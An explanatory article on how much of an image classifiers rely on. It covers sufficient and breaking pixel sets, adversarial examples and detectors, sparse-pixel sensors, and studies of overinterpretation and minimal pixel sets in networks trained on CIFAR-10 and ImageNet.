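# Sparse local evidence and whole-image evidence in image classifiers: what each means for explanation and for detecting adversarial inputs

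## What does it mean for a classifier to rely on a few pixels or on the whole image?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "ship". Most image classifiers today are neural networks. A training procedure adjusts the network's internal numbers, often millions of them, until the network labels a set of example pictures well. The trained network returns a label without an explanation, and it is seldom obvious which parts of the picture led to that label.

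Some image classifiers base the label on a handful of pixel positions, or on many small regions scored one at a time. Others can combine evidence from anywhere in the image. A decision that rests on little evidence looks easier to explain. It may also be easier or harder to overturn by tampering with the image, depending on the type of tampering. Researchers have not settled which design is easier to explain or which resists manipulation better, partly because people mean at least three different things when they say that a classifier relies on a few pixels.

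### From pixels to class scores

A computer stores a colour picture as a grid of whole numbers from 0 to 255, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). The lecture slides of Stanford CS231n (2025), a computer vision course, use the example of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Each photograph has 32 × 32 pixels, so a classifier receives 3,072 numbers. It returns a score for each of the ten classes and predicts the class with the highest score.

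The simplest way to get from pixel values to class scores is a linear classifier. It multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the products and a constant, using different weights for each class. The slides give an example of a four-pixel image with values 56, 231, 24 and 2. With the cat weights 0.2, −0.5, 0.1 and 2.0 and the constant 1.1, the cat score is 11.2 − 115.5 + 2.4 + 4.0 + 1.1 = −96.8. The dog score is 437.9, so the classifier picks "dog". Each pixel's effect is easy to see in these sums. The second pixel, for example, took 115.5 from the cat score and added 300.3 to the dog score. The softmax function then turns scores into positive numbers that sum to 1, which people read as the classifier's confidence. For example, it turns scores of 3.2, 5.1 and −1.7 into 0.13, 0.87 and 0.00.

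A deep network puts many layers of such sums between the pixels and the scores, with a simple non-linear step after each layer, so we can no longer easily trace how much each pixel contributes to a score. In a convolutional network, a common type for images, each value in the first layer depends on a small square of pixels, each value in the second layer depends on a small square of first-layer values, and so on. The part of the image that can affect a value is called its receptive field, and it grows with depth. Once the receptive field spans the picture, a class score can depend on combinations of distant pixels, and the network is a whole-image classifier, even if it needs only a small part of a given picture to classify it.

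### Three meanings of "few pixels"

A fixed-position classifier uses the same few pixel positions in every image, so changing the other pixels never changes the label. Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024) formalize this in *Local vs. Global Interpretability* as a "global" sufficient set, a set of input positions whose values determine the label for every possible input, whatever the values at the other positions. They prove that a classifier has only one minimal set of this kind, while a single input can have exponentially many sets that determine its label.

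A local-evidence classifier scores many small regions of an image separately, then combines them by adding the scores or taking a vote across regions. BagNet, for example, is a network that scores small squares of the image. Each piece of evidence comes from only a few pixels, though together the pieces may cover the whole image. The linear classifier above is an extreme case in which each region is a single number.

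In the third meaning, a classifier relies on a few pixels for a particular image if its label stays the same when most of that image is masked. Classifiers of any design can do this. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) masked 95% of the pixels in CIFAR-10 photographs and found that networks trained on full photographs classified the masked versions as accurately as the originals. They chose the remaining 5% separately for each photograph, so these were not fixed-position classifiers. The result also does not show that the networks ignored the other pixels when those pixels were visible. In *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025) look for minimal pixel sets in much larger networks. They likewise caution that such a set need not be the only information relevant to the decision,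 and that one image can contain several such sets.

### Two kinds of sufficiency

A classifier needs a full array of numbers, so masking a pixel means replacing its value with another, called the filler. *Explain Yourself, Briefly!* (Bassan, Eliav and Gur, 2025) distinguishes kinds of sufficient pixel sets by how the pixels outside the set are filled. A set is a sufficient pixel set if the label stays the same when all the other pixels take one stated filler, such as zero. It is a guaranteed sufficient set if the label stays the same whatever values the other pixels take. An intermediate version requires the label to stay the same with high probability when the other pixels take random values. Checking the first kind takes one run of the network, while checking the guaranteed kind requires a proof covering every possible filling.

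The two kinds of pixel set can differ greatly in size. *EXP-CAM* (2025) compares them on a small network for handwritten digits. The guaranteed sets typically included large connected regions of the digit, while 1–2% of the pixels were enough to keep the label and the confidence. The paper presents its small sets as the sharper explanations, but they meet a weaker requirement, so the comparison does not show that the larger sets include unnecessary pixels. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (2025) accepts guaranteed pixel sets as correct explanations but calls their interpretability questionable.

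A guarantee may also cover only a limited range of values, and that range can change how many inputs must stay fixed. In *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) use a classifier that takes three numbers and outputs 1 if the first lies strictly between 0 and 2 and four times the first is at least the sum of the other two. For the input (1, 1, 1), if the free numbers can take any value, all three must stay fixed to guarantee the output, because a large enough second or third number changes it. If the changes can add up to no more than 1, fixing the first number is enough.

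### Nine pixels

The opposite of a sufficient set is a breaking set, a set of pixels that can change the decision if altered. The relationship between the two is easiest to see in a toy image of nine pixels, each on or off. All nine pixels start on, and three classifiers each output "yes" for this image.

The first classifier answers "yes" if the centre pixel is on. Fixing that pixel guarantees the answer and switching it off reverses it, so the smallest guaranteed sufficient set and the smallest breaking set each contain one pixel. The second is a majority rule that answers "yes" if at least five pixels are on. Fixing any five guarantees the answer, and an attacker has to switch off five, leaving four on, to reverse it. The third answers "yes" if any pixel is on. Fixing any one pixel guarantees the answer, but an attacker has to switch off all nine to reverse it.

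If all nine pixels are off instead, all three classifiers answer "no". The numbers stay the same for the first two classifiers but swap for the third. All nine pixels must now stay off to guarantee "no", and switching on any one of them changes the answer to "yes".

| Rule for "yes" | All on: smallest guaranteed sufficient set | All on: smallest breaking set | All off: smallest guaranteed sufficient set | All off: smallest breaking set |
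|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre pixel on | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| At least five pixels on | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Any pixel on | 1 | 9 | 9 | 1 |

The centre rule and the "any" rule have equally small sufficient sets on the all-on image, but only the centre rule is a fixed-position classifier. The "any" rule uses all nine pixels. Like the majority rule, it counts the pixels that are on, but its threshold is one instead of five. We therefore can't infer from a small sufficient set that the rest of the image is unused, or how much of the image an attacker would have to alter.

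The choice of filler can also mislead. If the masked pixels of the all-on image are filled with "off", the majority rule needs five of the original pixels to still output "yes". If they are filled with "on", it needs none, because the filler alone produces the "yes".

A set of pixels guarantees a decision if and only if the remaining pixels are not a breaking set, as Bassan and colleagues note. Every breaking set must therefore share at least one pixel with every guaranteed sufficient set. Huang and Marques-Silva build on the full version of this result, in which the minimal sets of each kind determine those of the other. If an image contains several guaranteed sufficient sets with no pixel in common, an attacker has to alter at least one pixel in each to change the decision. The "any" rule on the all-on image has as much of this redundancy as nine pixels allow.

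The number of minimal sufficient sets is a poor measure of redundancy, though. The majority rule has 126 of them on the same image, and any two overlap. In *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*, Jiang, Khorram and Li (2022) divided photographs into 49 squares and searched for minimal groups of squares that kept at least 90% of the original confidence when the other squares were replaced with a blurred copy. They found between about 7 and 13 groups per photograph, depending on the network. Some networks, which they call "disjunctive", behaved like the "any" rule, with many small groups each enough for a confident answer. Others, which they call "compositional", built up confidence jointly from more squares. But the groups can overlap, and they suffice only when the other squares are blurred, so ten groups do not mean that an attacker must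 tamper in ten places.

A photograph in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025) also shows the difference between pixels that are sufficient for a label and pixels that are necessary for it. One set of pixels is enough for the label "ladybug". The paper also gives a set that is enough for that label and whose removal changes it to "leaf beetle".

An attribution map is an older and more familiar kind of explanation than a set of pixels. It gives every pixel a score for its estimated contribution to the decision and is usually shown as a coloured overlay. For a linear classifier, each score can be the pixel's value multiplied by its weight. A map can leave out how many pixels must change to alter the decision. When every pixel in the toy image is on, any method that treats interchangeable pixels alike gives the majority rule and the "any" rule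 the same map, with equal scores for all pixels, although it takes five changed pixels to alter the majority rule's decision and nine to alter the "any" rule's.

### Altered images

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that the classifier errs. The US standards institute NIST (2025) describes the alteration as often so small that a person still recognises the original class. Whether an alteration counts as small depends on how it is measured, and two measures matter most here.

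The L-infinity norm is the largest change at any single pixel. A limit on it lets every pixel change, but only slightly. Corbino (2026), in *A Mimetic Detector for Adversarial Image Perturbations*, gives an example with a limit of 16/255, which lets each colour value change by at most 16 on the scale from 0 to 255. Within that limit, one standard attack changed the label of a test photograph from "bell pepper" to "doormat", and another changed it to "maraca".

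The L0 norm counts how many pixels differ, regardless of how much. An attack with a small L0 limit can change only a few pixels, and if those pixels form one contiguous region, the change is a patch. A sticker is a physical patch, and NIST cites an attack in which researchers fooled a road-sign classifier with black and white stickers. Breaking sets describe this kind of attack directly, since the size of the smallest one is the minimum number of pixels an attacker must alter. They are less informative about faint changes, which may affect every pixel, because they don't measure how much each pixel must change.

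Real attackers are not limited to either kind. NIST reports a case in which researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images without using optimisation.

### Withstanding and detecting

A classifier withstands a manipulation if it still labels the altered picture correctly. A detector only has to flag the picture as manipulated, which looks easier. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) describes a typical use, in which a platform screens uploads for forbidden images. The system refuses a flagged upload without labeling it or trying to recover the original. That is enough for an upload filter, but a self-driving car that refuses to classify a stop sign must still decide whether to stop.

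Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, precisely defines robustness with and without a detector. Without a detector, a classifier is robust to changes up to a given distance if it correctly labels the clean image and every altered version within that distance. With a detector, the system must also label the clean image correctly, but it may either reject each altered version or label it correctly. Rejecting a clean image counts as an error, so a detector that rejects everything does not meet the definition.

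Detecting an altered image is easier than classifying it correctly, as the nine-pixel example shows. Suppose that the only genuine images are all-on and all-off. The majority rule then withstands any change of up to four pixels, while a detector that rejects every mixed image catches any change of up to eight. Tramèr proves that, for any measure of distance, one can turn a detector that works up to some distance into a classifier that withstands changes of up to half that distance. When the detector rejects a picture, the new classifier searches within half the distance for one that the detector accepts, and copies its label. The search can reach the clean original, and every other picture it can reach lies within the detector's full distance of the original, so any accepted picture has the right label. The search is far too slow for real networks, so the result yields no practical defence,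 but it can be used to check claims about detectors. Of 14 published detectors that Tramèr examined, 12 had reported results that would imply a classifier far more robust than any known at the time.

Many detectors have failed under serious attack. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), by Carlini and Wagner, examined ten detection methods and bypassed them all, some with attacks that ignored the defence. Attackers who know the defence and adapt to it are a harder test, so *GraphRectify* (2026) reports its detector's results against them. Corbino's detector inspects only the picture, looking for the jagged pixel noise that standard attacks leave. Its readings for altered and clean versions of one test photograph differed by a factor of between 1.9 and 5, but an equally strong, smooth change left the reading within 1% of the clean value. An attacker who knew the defence would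 first test whether a smooth change can also fool the classifier.

Adversarial training helps a classifier withstand altered inputs, and NIST counts it among the few defences that have held up. Engineers generate altered inputs during training and teach the network their correct labels, which usually somewhat lowers accuracy on clean pictures. A certificate provides a stronger guarantee, a proof that no change of a stated kind and size can alter a given decision, however much the attacker knows. It covers only that kind and size of change, so a certificate against faint changes does not protect against a sticker.

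## How few fixed pixel positions are enough to classify images?

The number of positions needed depends heavily on the task. Six are nearly enough to tell a handwritten 0 from a 1. About fifteen are enough to tell cats from dogs 80% of the time in small pictures of their faces. In a recent comparison of selection methods on images of ten kinds of clothing, the only method that lost no accuracy kept 90% of the pixels. Engineers look for small sets mainly to save money, energy or time by using fewer sensors.

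### Choosing the positions

There are too many combinations of pixels to try them all. MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, has greyscale images of 28 × 28 pixels, and there are more than 300 trillion ways to pick six pixels out of 784. The usual shortcut is to train the classifier with a sparsity penalty, which adds to its error an amount proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values (the L1 norm). The penalty per unit of weight is the same for small weights as for large ones, so a pixel that reduces the error by less than its penalty ends up with a weight of exactly zero. A penalty on the squares of the weights nearly vanishes for small weights, so it shrinks them but seldom removes any.

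The penalty also shrinks the weights of the selected pixels, so engineers often fit a new classifier on those pixels alone. *LassoNet* (2019), which presents a selection method for neural networks, trains a new network from scratch after the selection.

In a neural network, each input pixel has many weights, and the network ignores the pixel only when all of them are zero. The penalty therefore has to treat each pixel's weights as a group. *Sparse-Input Neural Network using Group Concave Regularization* (2023) tests such penalties on MNIST 7s and 8s, using 500 training images and repeating the experiment 100 times with fresh samples. A standard group penalty consistently selected the relevant pixels in the central area of the image but kept too many others. The paper's two alternatives also selected the relevant pixels, and picked irrelevant ones much less often.

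### Six pixels for two digits

In *Sparse pixel image sensor*, Mennel, Polyushkin and colleagues (2021) trained two linear classifiers to separate MNIST 0s from 1s. The first used all 784 pixels and was trained on 90% of the images. It gave almost every pixel a non-zero weight and labelled 99.8% of the remaining images correctly. The second had non-zero weights on only six pixels, less than 0.8% of the image, and reached 99.1%, which is about seven more mistakes per thousand images. An attacker could change the second classifier's output only by altering one or more of those six pixels.

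To find the six pixels, they began with principal component analysis, which finds the patterns along which the training images vary most. Each pattern assigns a weight to every pixel. They kept the six strongest patterns, which reduced each image to six numbers, and trained a linear classifier on those numbers. Infinitely many sets of pixel weights give the same output as this classifier on each of the six patterns. They chose the set with the smallest L1 norm, which has at most six non-zero weights.

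A two-pixel image shows why this works. Suppose that the images vary along a single pattern, with strength 0.8 in the first pixel and 0.6 in the second, and that the classifier must give this pattern a score of 1. Weights of 0.8 and 0.6 do so, because 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 1, and their L1 norm is 1.4. A weight of 1.25 on the first pixel alone also gives 0.8 × 1.25 = 1, but its L1 norm is 1.25, so minimizing the norm drops the second pixel. Deleting the smaller weight from the first solution would leave a score of 0.64. With one pattern, lowering the decision threshold would correct for this, but with six patterns the deletions also change how strongly the classifier responds to each pattern relative to the others. Mennel and colleagues stress that cutting the small weights from their 784-pixel classifier does not produce the six-pixel result.

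The two solutions agree only on images that follow the pattern. If the second pixel departs from it, the one-pixel classifier's output doesn't change, and if the first pixel does, the error affects that output more than it affects the other solution's. Real digits contain detail that six patterns leave out, which helps to explain the loss of 0.7 percentage points.

Mennel and colleagues also built the classifier as a chip with 14 × 14 light detectors. A voltage sets the strength and sign of each detector's response to light, so the detectors themselves apply the weights. The chip reads seven detectors one after another, adds up their currents and compares the total with a threshold. It correctly classified 98.3% of more than 2,000 projected digits, against an expected 99.7%, and the researchers attribute the difference to imperfections in the device. They suggest that a camera could run in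 this low-power mode and switch to full images once it detects a certain scene or gesture.

It is easy to tell a 1 from a 0 by one pixel, since a 1 usually has ink in the middle of the image, where a 0 has a hole. *Comparing pairs of MNIST digits based on one pixel* (dgrtwo, 2017) provides code that scores single pixels on how well they tell two digits apart. *Distinguishing pairs of classes on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST with just one pixel* (2021), a blog post, recounts how this kind of result was used to argue for Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing pictures meant to replace MNIST. Its creators argue that MNIST is too easy, citing the finding that one pixel separates most pairs of digits fairly well.

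### Fifteen pixels for cats and dogs

Brunton, Brunton and colleagues (2013), in *Optimal Sensor Placement and Enhanced Sparsity for Classification*, applied the same kind of L1 selection to a harder test: photographs of animals. They used 121 pictures of cats and 121 of dogs, each with 64 × 64 = 4,096 pixels. They trained linear classifiers on a random 90% of the pictures and tested them on the other 10%, repeating this 400 times. Each time, they compared three kinds of input: pixels at learned positions, the same number of pixels at random positions, and the same number of principal components. A principal component is a single number, but computing it requires every pixel in the picture.

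The learned positions did almost as well as the principal components and consistently better than the random positions. Accuracy levelled off at around 80% with about fifteen inputs, and Brunton and colleagues suspect that the classifier began to overfit the training pictures when given more. Fifteen pixels are less than 0.4% of the picture. With a linear classifier, then, a few pixels can replace a few whole-image measurements with little loss of accuracy. Whether they can replace everything a more powerful classifier could extract from the picture remains untested, because all three versions used a linear rule and a small training set.

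Random positions also did much better than guessing, and the gap between them and the chosen positions shrank as more were used. The method did almost as well choosing among 400 randomly sampled pixels as among all 4,096, so good accuracy doesn't depend on one exact set of fifteen. *Sequential Attention for Feature Selection* (2022), which selects 50 pixels on MNIST, notes that neighbouring pixels tend to carry redundant information, and a pixel next to the best position can often replace it.

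### Eight measurements of the whole image

A single-pixel camera lights an object with a known pattern, and one detector records the total light that comes back. Each reading is a weighted sum over the whole image, not the value of one pixel. Porat, Eden and Cohen (2026), in *LIPS-PC*, simulated such a camera and trained its patterns together with a neural network that turns the readings into a label. The patterns are the same for every image.

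With eight learned patterns, the system identified MNIST digits with 95.36% accuracy, compared with 80.39% for eight standard cosine patterns and 60.44% for eight random ones. With 128 patterns, the type of pattern hardly mattered, since all the types tested scored between 98.6% and 99.1%. On Fashion-MNIST, which has ten classes of clothing and accessories, eight learned patterns gave 85.38%.

The camera's 95.36% accuracy from eight patterns and the sparse sensor's 99.1% from six pixels don't show that pixels work better, because the camera had to choose among ten digits and the sensor between only two. The camera also had advantages. Its eight readings draw on all 1,024 pixels of the slightly enlarged images, and a deep network interprets them, while the sensor compares one weighted sum of six values with a threshold. A system that uses such patterns is therefore a whole-image classifier,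 even if it records only a few numbers. Porat and colleagues also ran each experiment only once and without detector noise, and they left natural photographs for later work.

Fashion-MNIST allows a closer comparison. *LassoNet* reports 80.0% accuracy from 50 selected pixels and 83.3% from all 784, using a network with one hidden layer. Porat and colleagues got 85.38% from eight patterns. Eight weighted sums of an image can't contain more information than the image itself, so their lead over the 784-pixel result must come from the network or its training. Part of their lead over the 50-pixel result probably does too. The cat and dog experiment is better evidence because it kept the classifier and the pictures the same.

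### How many pixels do ten classes need?

The 50-pixel result on clothing loses 3.3 percentage points of accuracy. The selection method also matters at that size, since three other methods in the same comparison scored between 67.1% and 79.3% with 50 pixels. *Minimal Sufficient Representations for Self-interpretable Deep Neural Networks* (Tan, Liu and Lin, 2026) did not fix the number of pixels in advance. It compared its own method, DeepIn, with LassoNet, another selection method called DFS, and a plain network that uses every pixel. Its results are averages over ten runs.

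| Method | MNIST accuracy | MNIST pixels kept | Fashion-MNIST accuracy | Fashion-MNIST pixels kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 95.8% | 784 | 88.7% | 784 |
| DFS | 95.3% | 431 | 87.9% | 470 |
| LassoNet | 95.1% | 413 | 84.1% | 541 |
| DeepIn | 97.3% | 457 | 89.2% | 716 |

On MNIST's digits, all three methods dropped over 40% of the pixels with little or no loss of accuracy. Many of those pixels were probably useless. *Model-based feature selection for neural networks* (2023) points out that far more pixels are "dead" in MNIST than in Fashion-MNIST, meaning that they never change across the training images or change in only a few. On Fashion-MNIST's clothing, DFS and LassoNet lost accuracy, while DeepIn did not but dropped only 68 pixels.

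Tan and colleagues suggest that DFS and LassoNet were less accurate because a single pixel carries little information. Lines, shapes and textures are combinations of pixels, so a penalty applied to each pixel separately may discard pixels that matter only together. DeepIn passes weighted sums of pixels to the network, and penalises both the number of sums and the number of pixels used in them. It also prunes the network, so its higher accuracy is not evidence that ignoring pixels helps.

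These counts are not minimums, because Tan and colleagues tuned DeepIn's penalties for the best accuracy on held-out images. A stronger penalty would keep fewer pixels but cause more mistakes. The counts for DFS and LassoNet also varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of about 130 to 240 pixels, compared with about four for DeepIn. Each run of DFS or LassoNet would therefore give a rather different answer about which positions matter.

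### Why the images have to line up

A fixed-position classifier uses the same pixel positions in every image, whatever part of the object is there. Suppose that in a 3 × 3 image, a 1 is a vertical bar in the middle column and a 0 is a ring of the eight outer pixels. The centre pixel alone distinguishes them, since it is on for the bar and off for the ring. If the bar can be in any of the three columns, the centre pixel no longer works, because it is also off when the bar is at the side, and no other single pixel works either. The top left and top right corners together are enough, because the ring turns on both and the bar at most one, but the classifier has to consider them in combination. Larger images allow many more shifts, as well as changes of size and angle, and each adds cases that the classifier must distinguish using the chosen positions.

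MNIST avoids most of this because its makers centred the digits and scaled them to a similar size. The faces in a second experiment by Brunton and colleagues were also aligned and cropped, and only the lighting varied much. The selected positions clustered around the eyes, nose and corners of the mouth. For cats and dogs, they clustered around the eyes, mouth, forehead and tops of the ears, which could happen only because these features fall in roughly the same places in each picture. The classifier failed most often on all-black or all-white animals and on dogs with pointed ears. Fur colour can change a pixel's value as much as species does, even when the faces line up perfectly.

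More classes also require more positions. With two classes, the method of Brunton and colleagues needs at most one pixel per principal component. With more classes, if the method picks positions separately for each distinction between classes, the limit is the number of components times one less than the number of classes. With 15 components, the limit is 15 positions for two classes, 135 for ten and 14,985 for a thousand. The last figure is more than three times the number of pixels in the cat and dog pictures. An additional penalty makes the distinctions share positions. In an example with three faces and ten components, it cut the number of positions from 20 to 15. In general, reducing the number this way lowers accuracy somewhat. Telling more classes apart also tends to require more components.

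Convolutional networks handle shifts better because they apply the same weights across the whole image. This advantage is hard to measure on MNIST because linear classifiers, fully connected networks and convolutional networks all exceed 90% accuracy on it, according to *Scaling Down Deep Learning with MNIST-1D* (2020). Success with a few fixed pixel positions on MNIST is therefore weak evidence that the same approach would work on ordinary photographs.

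### When one pixel gives the class away

Training can make an ordinary network depend on a fixed position, or come close to it, even though nobody designed it to. In *One-Pixel Shortcut*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022) tried to stop people from training networks on pictures without permission by altering one pixel in every CIFAR-10 training photograph so that it revealed the class. Networks of six designs learned to label the altered photographs almost perfectly, but scored between 11% and 22% on unaltered test photographs, where guessing gives 10%. ResNet-18, a common network, fell from 94.0% to 15.6%. Networks with between 0.4 million and 146 million weights all scored between 14% and 22%, so size did not protect them.

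The altered photographs still contained what was needed to classify them properly, since a network trained on the originals labelled 99.5% of them correctly. In another test, Wu and colleagues copied the pixels that marked each class onto photographs of other classes. The network trained on altered photographs chose the class marked by the pixel, rather than the class shown in the picture, 72% of the time. It had learned to rely on the easiest clue that separated the classes. Such clues also occur by accident. Wu and colleagues give the example of cows, which mostly appear on grass. Pixels near the borders of photographs in ImageNet, a much larger collection, may be another case.

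Adversarial training did not help. It gave 82.7% accuracy on clean test photographs when the training photographs were clean, but 11.1% when the training photographs contained the telling pixel. The version tested prepares a network for faint changes across the image, whereas the telling pixel is a large change in one place. Covering a random part of each training photograph raised accuracy to 61.7%, and adding random distortions brought it to 79.7%.

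These networks were not strictly fixed-position classifiers. Their standard training cropped and mirrored the photographs at random, so the informative pixel did not always appear at the same coordinates, and the networks must have learned to recognise it across a range of positions. A classifier that read only one coordinate would have missed the pixel whenever cropping moved it.

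## How much of an image do ordinary networks need?

An ordinary network takes every pixel as input, so we have to ask picture by picture how much of the image it needs to give the same label. Published averages for ImageNet photographs range from about 1% to 25% of the pixels. Some of this range comes from differences between the networks, and much of the rest comes from how each study replaces the hidden pixels, searches for pixels to hide, and defines what counts as the same decision.

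### Hiding pixels one at a time

Carter and colleagues find a sufficient pixel set by hiding a photograph bit by bit from a network that has already classified it. On CIFAR-10, the search has four steps:

1. Hide each remaining pixel in turn, using the average value over all images as the filler, and record the network's confidence in its original label.
2. Permanently hide the pixel whose absence hurt the confidence least.
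3. Repeat until every pixel is hidden, and note the order.
4. Starting from the fully hidden picture, restore pixels in reverse order until the confidence reaches a threshold, such as 99%.

The restored pixels are the sufficient set. They may not be the smallest sufficient set, because the search fixes the order one pixel at a time and never revises it. The search runs the network about 525,000 times for the 1,024 pixels of a CIFAR-10 photograph, which takes 30 to 60 seconds.

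At a threshold of 99%, the sets for three networks averaged 22 to 26 pixels, or 2.2% to 2.5% of the image. In the experiment that masked 95% of the pixels, Carter and colleagues kept the 51 or so that the search had hidden last. The networks were slightly more confident about these pixels than about the full images, by 1.2 to 3.5 percentage points on average. When given the same number of random pixels, the networks did no better than guessing.

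| Network | Trained on full photographs, tested on full photographs | Same network, selected 5% | Same network, random 5% | New network trained and tested on selected 5% | New network trained and tested on random 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.5% | 92.5% | 10.0% | 92.5% | 50.3% |
| ResNet18 | 95.2% | 94.8% | 10.1% | 95.0% | 51.3% |
| VGG16 | 93.7% | 93.3% | 10.0% | 92.6% | 53.7% |

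### What the selected pixels contain

Networks can be overconfident about strange inputs, so high confidence doesn't show that the 51 pixels contain real evidence of the class. To check, Carter and colleagues trained new networks on only the masked photographs. The new networks labelled masked test photographs about as well as ordinary networks label full ones. Carter and colleagues conclude that the sparse patterns are real regularities of the dataset that networks can learn, though they mean nothing to people. They call relying on such patterns "overinterpretation", and stress that test accuracy can't reveal it, because the same patterns occur in the test photographs.

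But the selection itself may explain part of that accuracy. The search used the original network, which had access to the whole photograph, to choose pixels that would keep that network's label. If a search kept the top row of every cat picture and the bottom row of every dog picture, a new network could learn to tell the animals apart by the position of the visible row, even if the row were plain grey.

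The accuracies fit this reading. ResNet20 scores 92.5% with full photographs, but 94.9% when trained and tested on only the pixels selected with ResNet18, almost exactly ResNet18's own score on those pixels. VGG16 also scores 94.9% on them, up from 93.7% on full photographs. ResNet18 falls from 95.2% to 92.5% on the pixels selected with ResNet20. The scores follow the network used for the selection, which suggests that the selection had already done part of the classification. Carter and colleagues take the success across designs as a sign that the pixels carry valid signals for any network, but they did not test how much of the signal lies in the choice of pixels.

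Random pixels avoid this problem, because their positions don't depend on the picture. New networks trained on a random 5% of the pixels reached 50% to 54% accuracy, about five times the rate of guessing. This is better evidence of how well networks can classify a small photograph from 51 pixels, and it is well below the accuracy with the whole image.

Ordinary networks classify far fewer photographs correctly from the selected pixels if they played no part in the selection. One ResNet18 correctly labelled 94.8% of the photographs when they were masked to show only the pixels its own search had selected. A second ResNet18, trained on the same data from different random starting weights, correctly labelled 25.8%. ResNet20 and VGG16 correctly labelled 29.2% and 27.5%.

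Carter and colleagues showed four volunteers parts of 100 photographs that the networks had classified correctly and confidently. The volunteers named 19.2% correctly from 5% of the pixels, 40.0% from 30% and 68.2% from half, while people get about 94% of full CIFAR-10 photographs right. Most of the gap between the volunteers and the network at 5% probably arises because the search tailored the pixels to that particular network, rather than from a difference between human and machine vision. Networks not involved in the search scored only six to ten percentage points higher than the volunteers. These results don't settle whether such pixels can still explain the network's decision to a person.

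### Border pixels on ImageNet

Hiding one pixel at a time is far too slow for ImageNet, because a 299 × 299 pixel image would take about 4 billion runs of the network. Carter and colleagues instead use the gradient, which estimates how the confidence would change if each pixel faded slightly and takes only one pass back through the network. Their faster search hides the 100 pixels that seem least needed, recalculates the gradient and repeats. It processes 32 photographs in one to two minutes.

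In Inception v3, a convolutional network, an average of 9.1% of the image was enough for 90% confidence. The average varied by class, from 1.1% for bearskin hats to 40.0% for English foxhounds. When Carter and colleagues kept 10% of the pixels in every photograph, Inception v3 labelled 73.9% of the photographs correctly, compared with 77.2% for full images. ResNet50 did much worse, labelling 45.1% correctly with 10% of the pixels and 68.4% with 20%, compared with 76.1% for full images. So a tenth of the image is enough for Inception v3 but not for ResNet50, at least with this search.

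Many of the pixel sets lay along the edges of the photograph. For a pizza, the pixels traced the plate and the table, and for a traffic light they were in the sky. Carter and colleagues infer that the network relies heavily on backgrounds, but their own checks weaken that inference. The fast search also produced edge-heavy sets on CIFAR-10, where the slower search had put the pixels elsewhere. The slower search had produced a cluster along the bottom edge for ResNet20, but that cluster mostly disappeared when the researchers broke ties between equally dispensable pixels at random.

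Carter and colleagues reply that every set is valid because the network still assigns the same label when given only that set. That is true, and it shows that border pixels can be enough. But if two searches find sufficient sets in different places, a set's location partly reflects the search, so it is weak evidence of which parts of the photograph the network relies on when given the whole image.

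### Ensembles and input dropout

Two changes made the CIFAR-10 sets larger. The first was ensembling, which averages the class scores of several separately trained networks. An ensemble of five ResNet18 networks reached 96.1% accuracy, compared with 95.2% for a single one, and needed more pixels to reach the same confidence. Carter and colleagues suggest that each member responds to different pixels, so a set has to give several members high confidence at once. Sets transfer poorly between networks, which supports this.

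The other change was input dropout, which sets a random 20% of the pixels to zero, both in training and in use. ResNet18's accuracy fell from 95.2% to 94.2% on clean photographs but rose from 75.1% to 80.4% on photographs with noise, blur or other damage. Carter and colleagues suggest that zeroing random pixels disrupts fragile patterns.

They recommend both methods for high-stakes uses. They treat a larger set of pixels as better because the volunteers recognised more when more pixels were visible. But people would recognise more from almost any larger part of a picture, so size alone doesn't show that the evidence is more meaningful. The higher accuracy on damaged photographs is a firmer reason to use input dropout. Adversarial training did not solve the problem, since one network trained that way still classified sparse remnants confidently.

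### Fifteen networks compared

Kelly and colleagues measured minimal pixel sets in 15 networks, three from each of five design families, using 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Their search tool, ReX, divides a photograph into four parts, hides different combinations of them by setting their pixels to zero, and checks which combinations keep the network's top label. It gives each part a score, called responsibility, that estimates the part's influence on the label. It then splits the parts from the successful combinations into smaller ones and tests those.

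ReX repeats the procedure 20 times from different random divisions to give every pixel a responsibility score. It then restores pixels to an empty picture, highest score first, until the original label returns. ReX sets no confidence threshold, so the label may return with very low confidence.

| Design family | Average set, as share of the image | Accuracy on 500 photographs |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-V2 | 5.0–8.1% | 88.0–89.4% |
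| EVA | 5.4–7.0% | 89.0–89.4% |
| ViT | 9.9–15.6% | 87.2–90.0% |
| ResNet-152 | 13.4–14.4% | 82.8–84.2% |
| Inception | 23.0–25.0% | 80.0–84.0% |

ViT and EVA are vision transformers, which cut a picture into squares and process the squares together. The other three families are convolutional. ConvNeXt-V2 Huge v1 has the smallest average, 5.0%, followed by EVA Giant, which has about a billion weights, at 5.4%. Inception-ResNet V2 has the largest, 25.0%. Design type does not explain the order, since the two smallest averages come from a convolutional network and a transformer.

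The sets also lay in different places. Kelly and colleagues measured overlap with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the number of shared pixels divided by the combined size of the two sets. It is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets with no pixels in common. For pairs of the best networks from each family, the average ranged from 0.14 for EVA and Inception to 0.30 for ConvNeXt and ViT. Differences in set size explain some of the low overlap. If a set covering 5% of the image lies entirely inside one covering 23%, their Dice coefficient is still only about 0.36. But size doesn't explain all of it, because EVA and ConvNeXt have sets of similar size and their overlap averaged 0.29.

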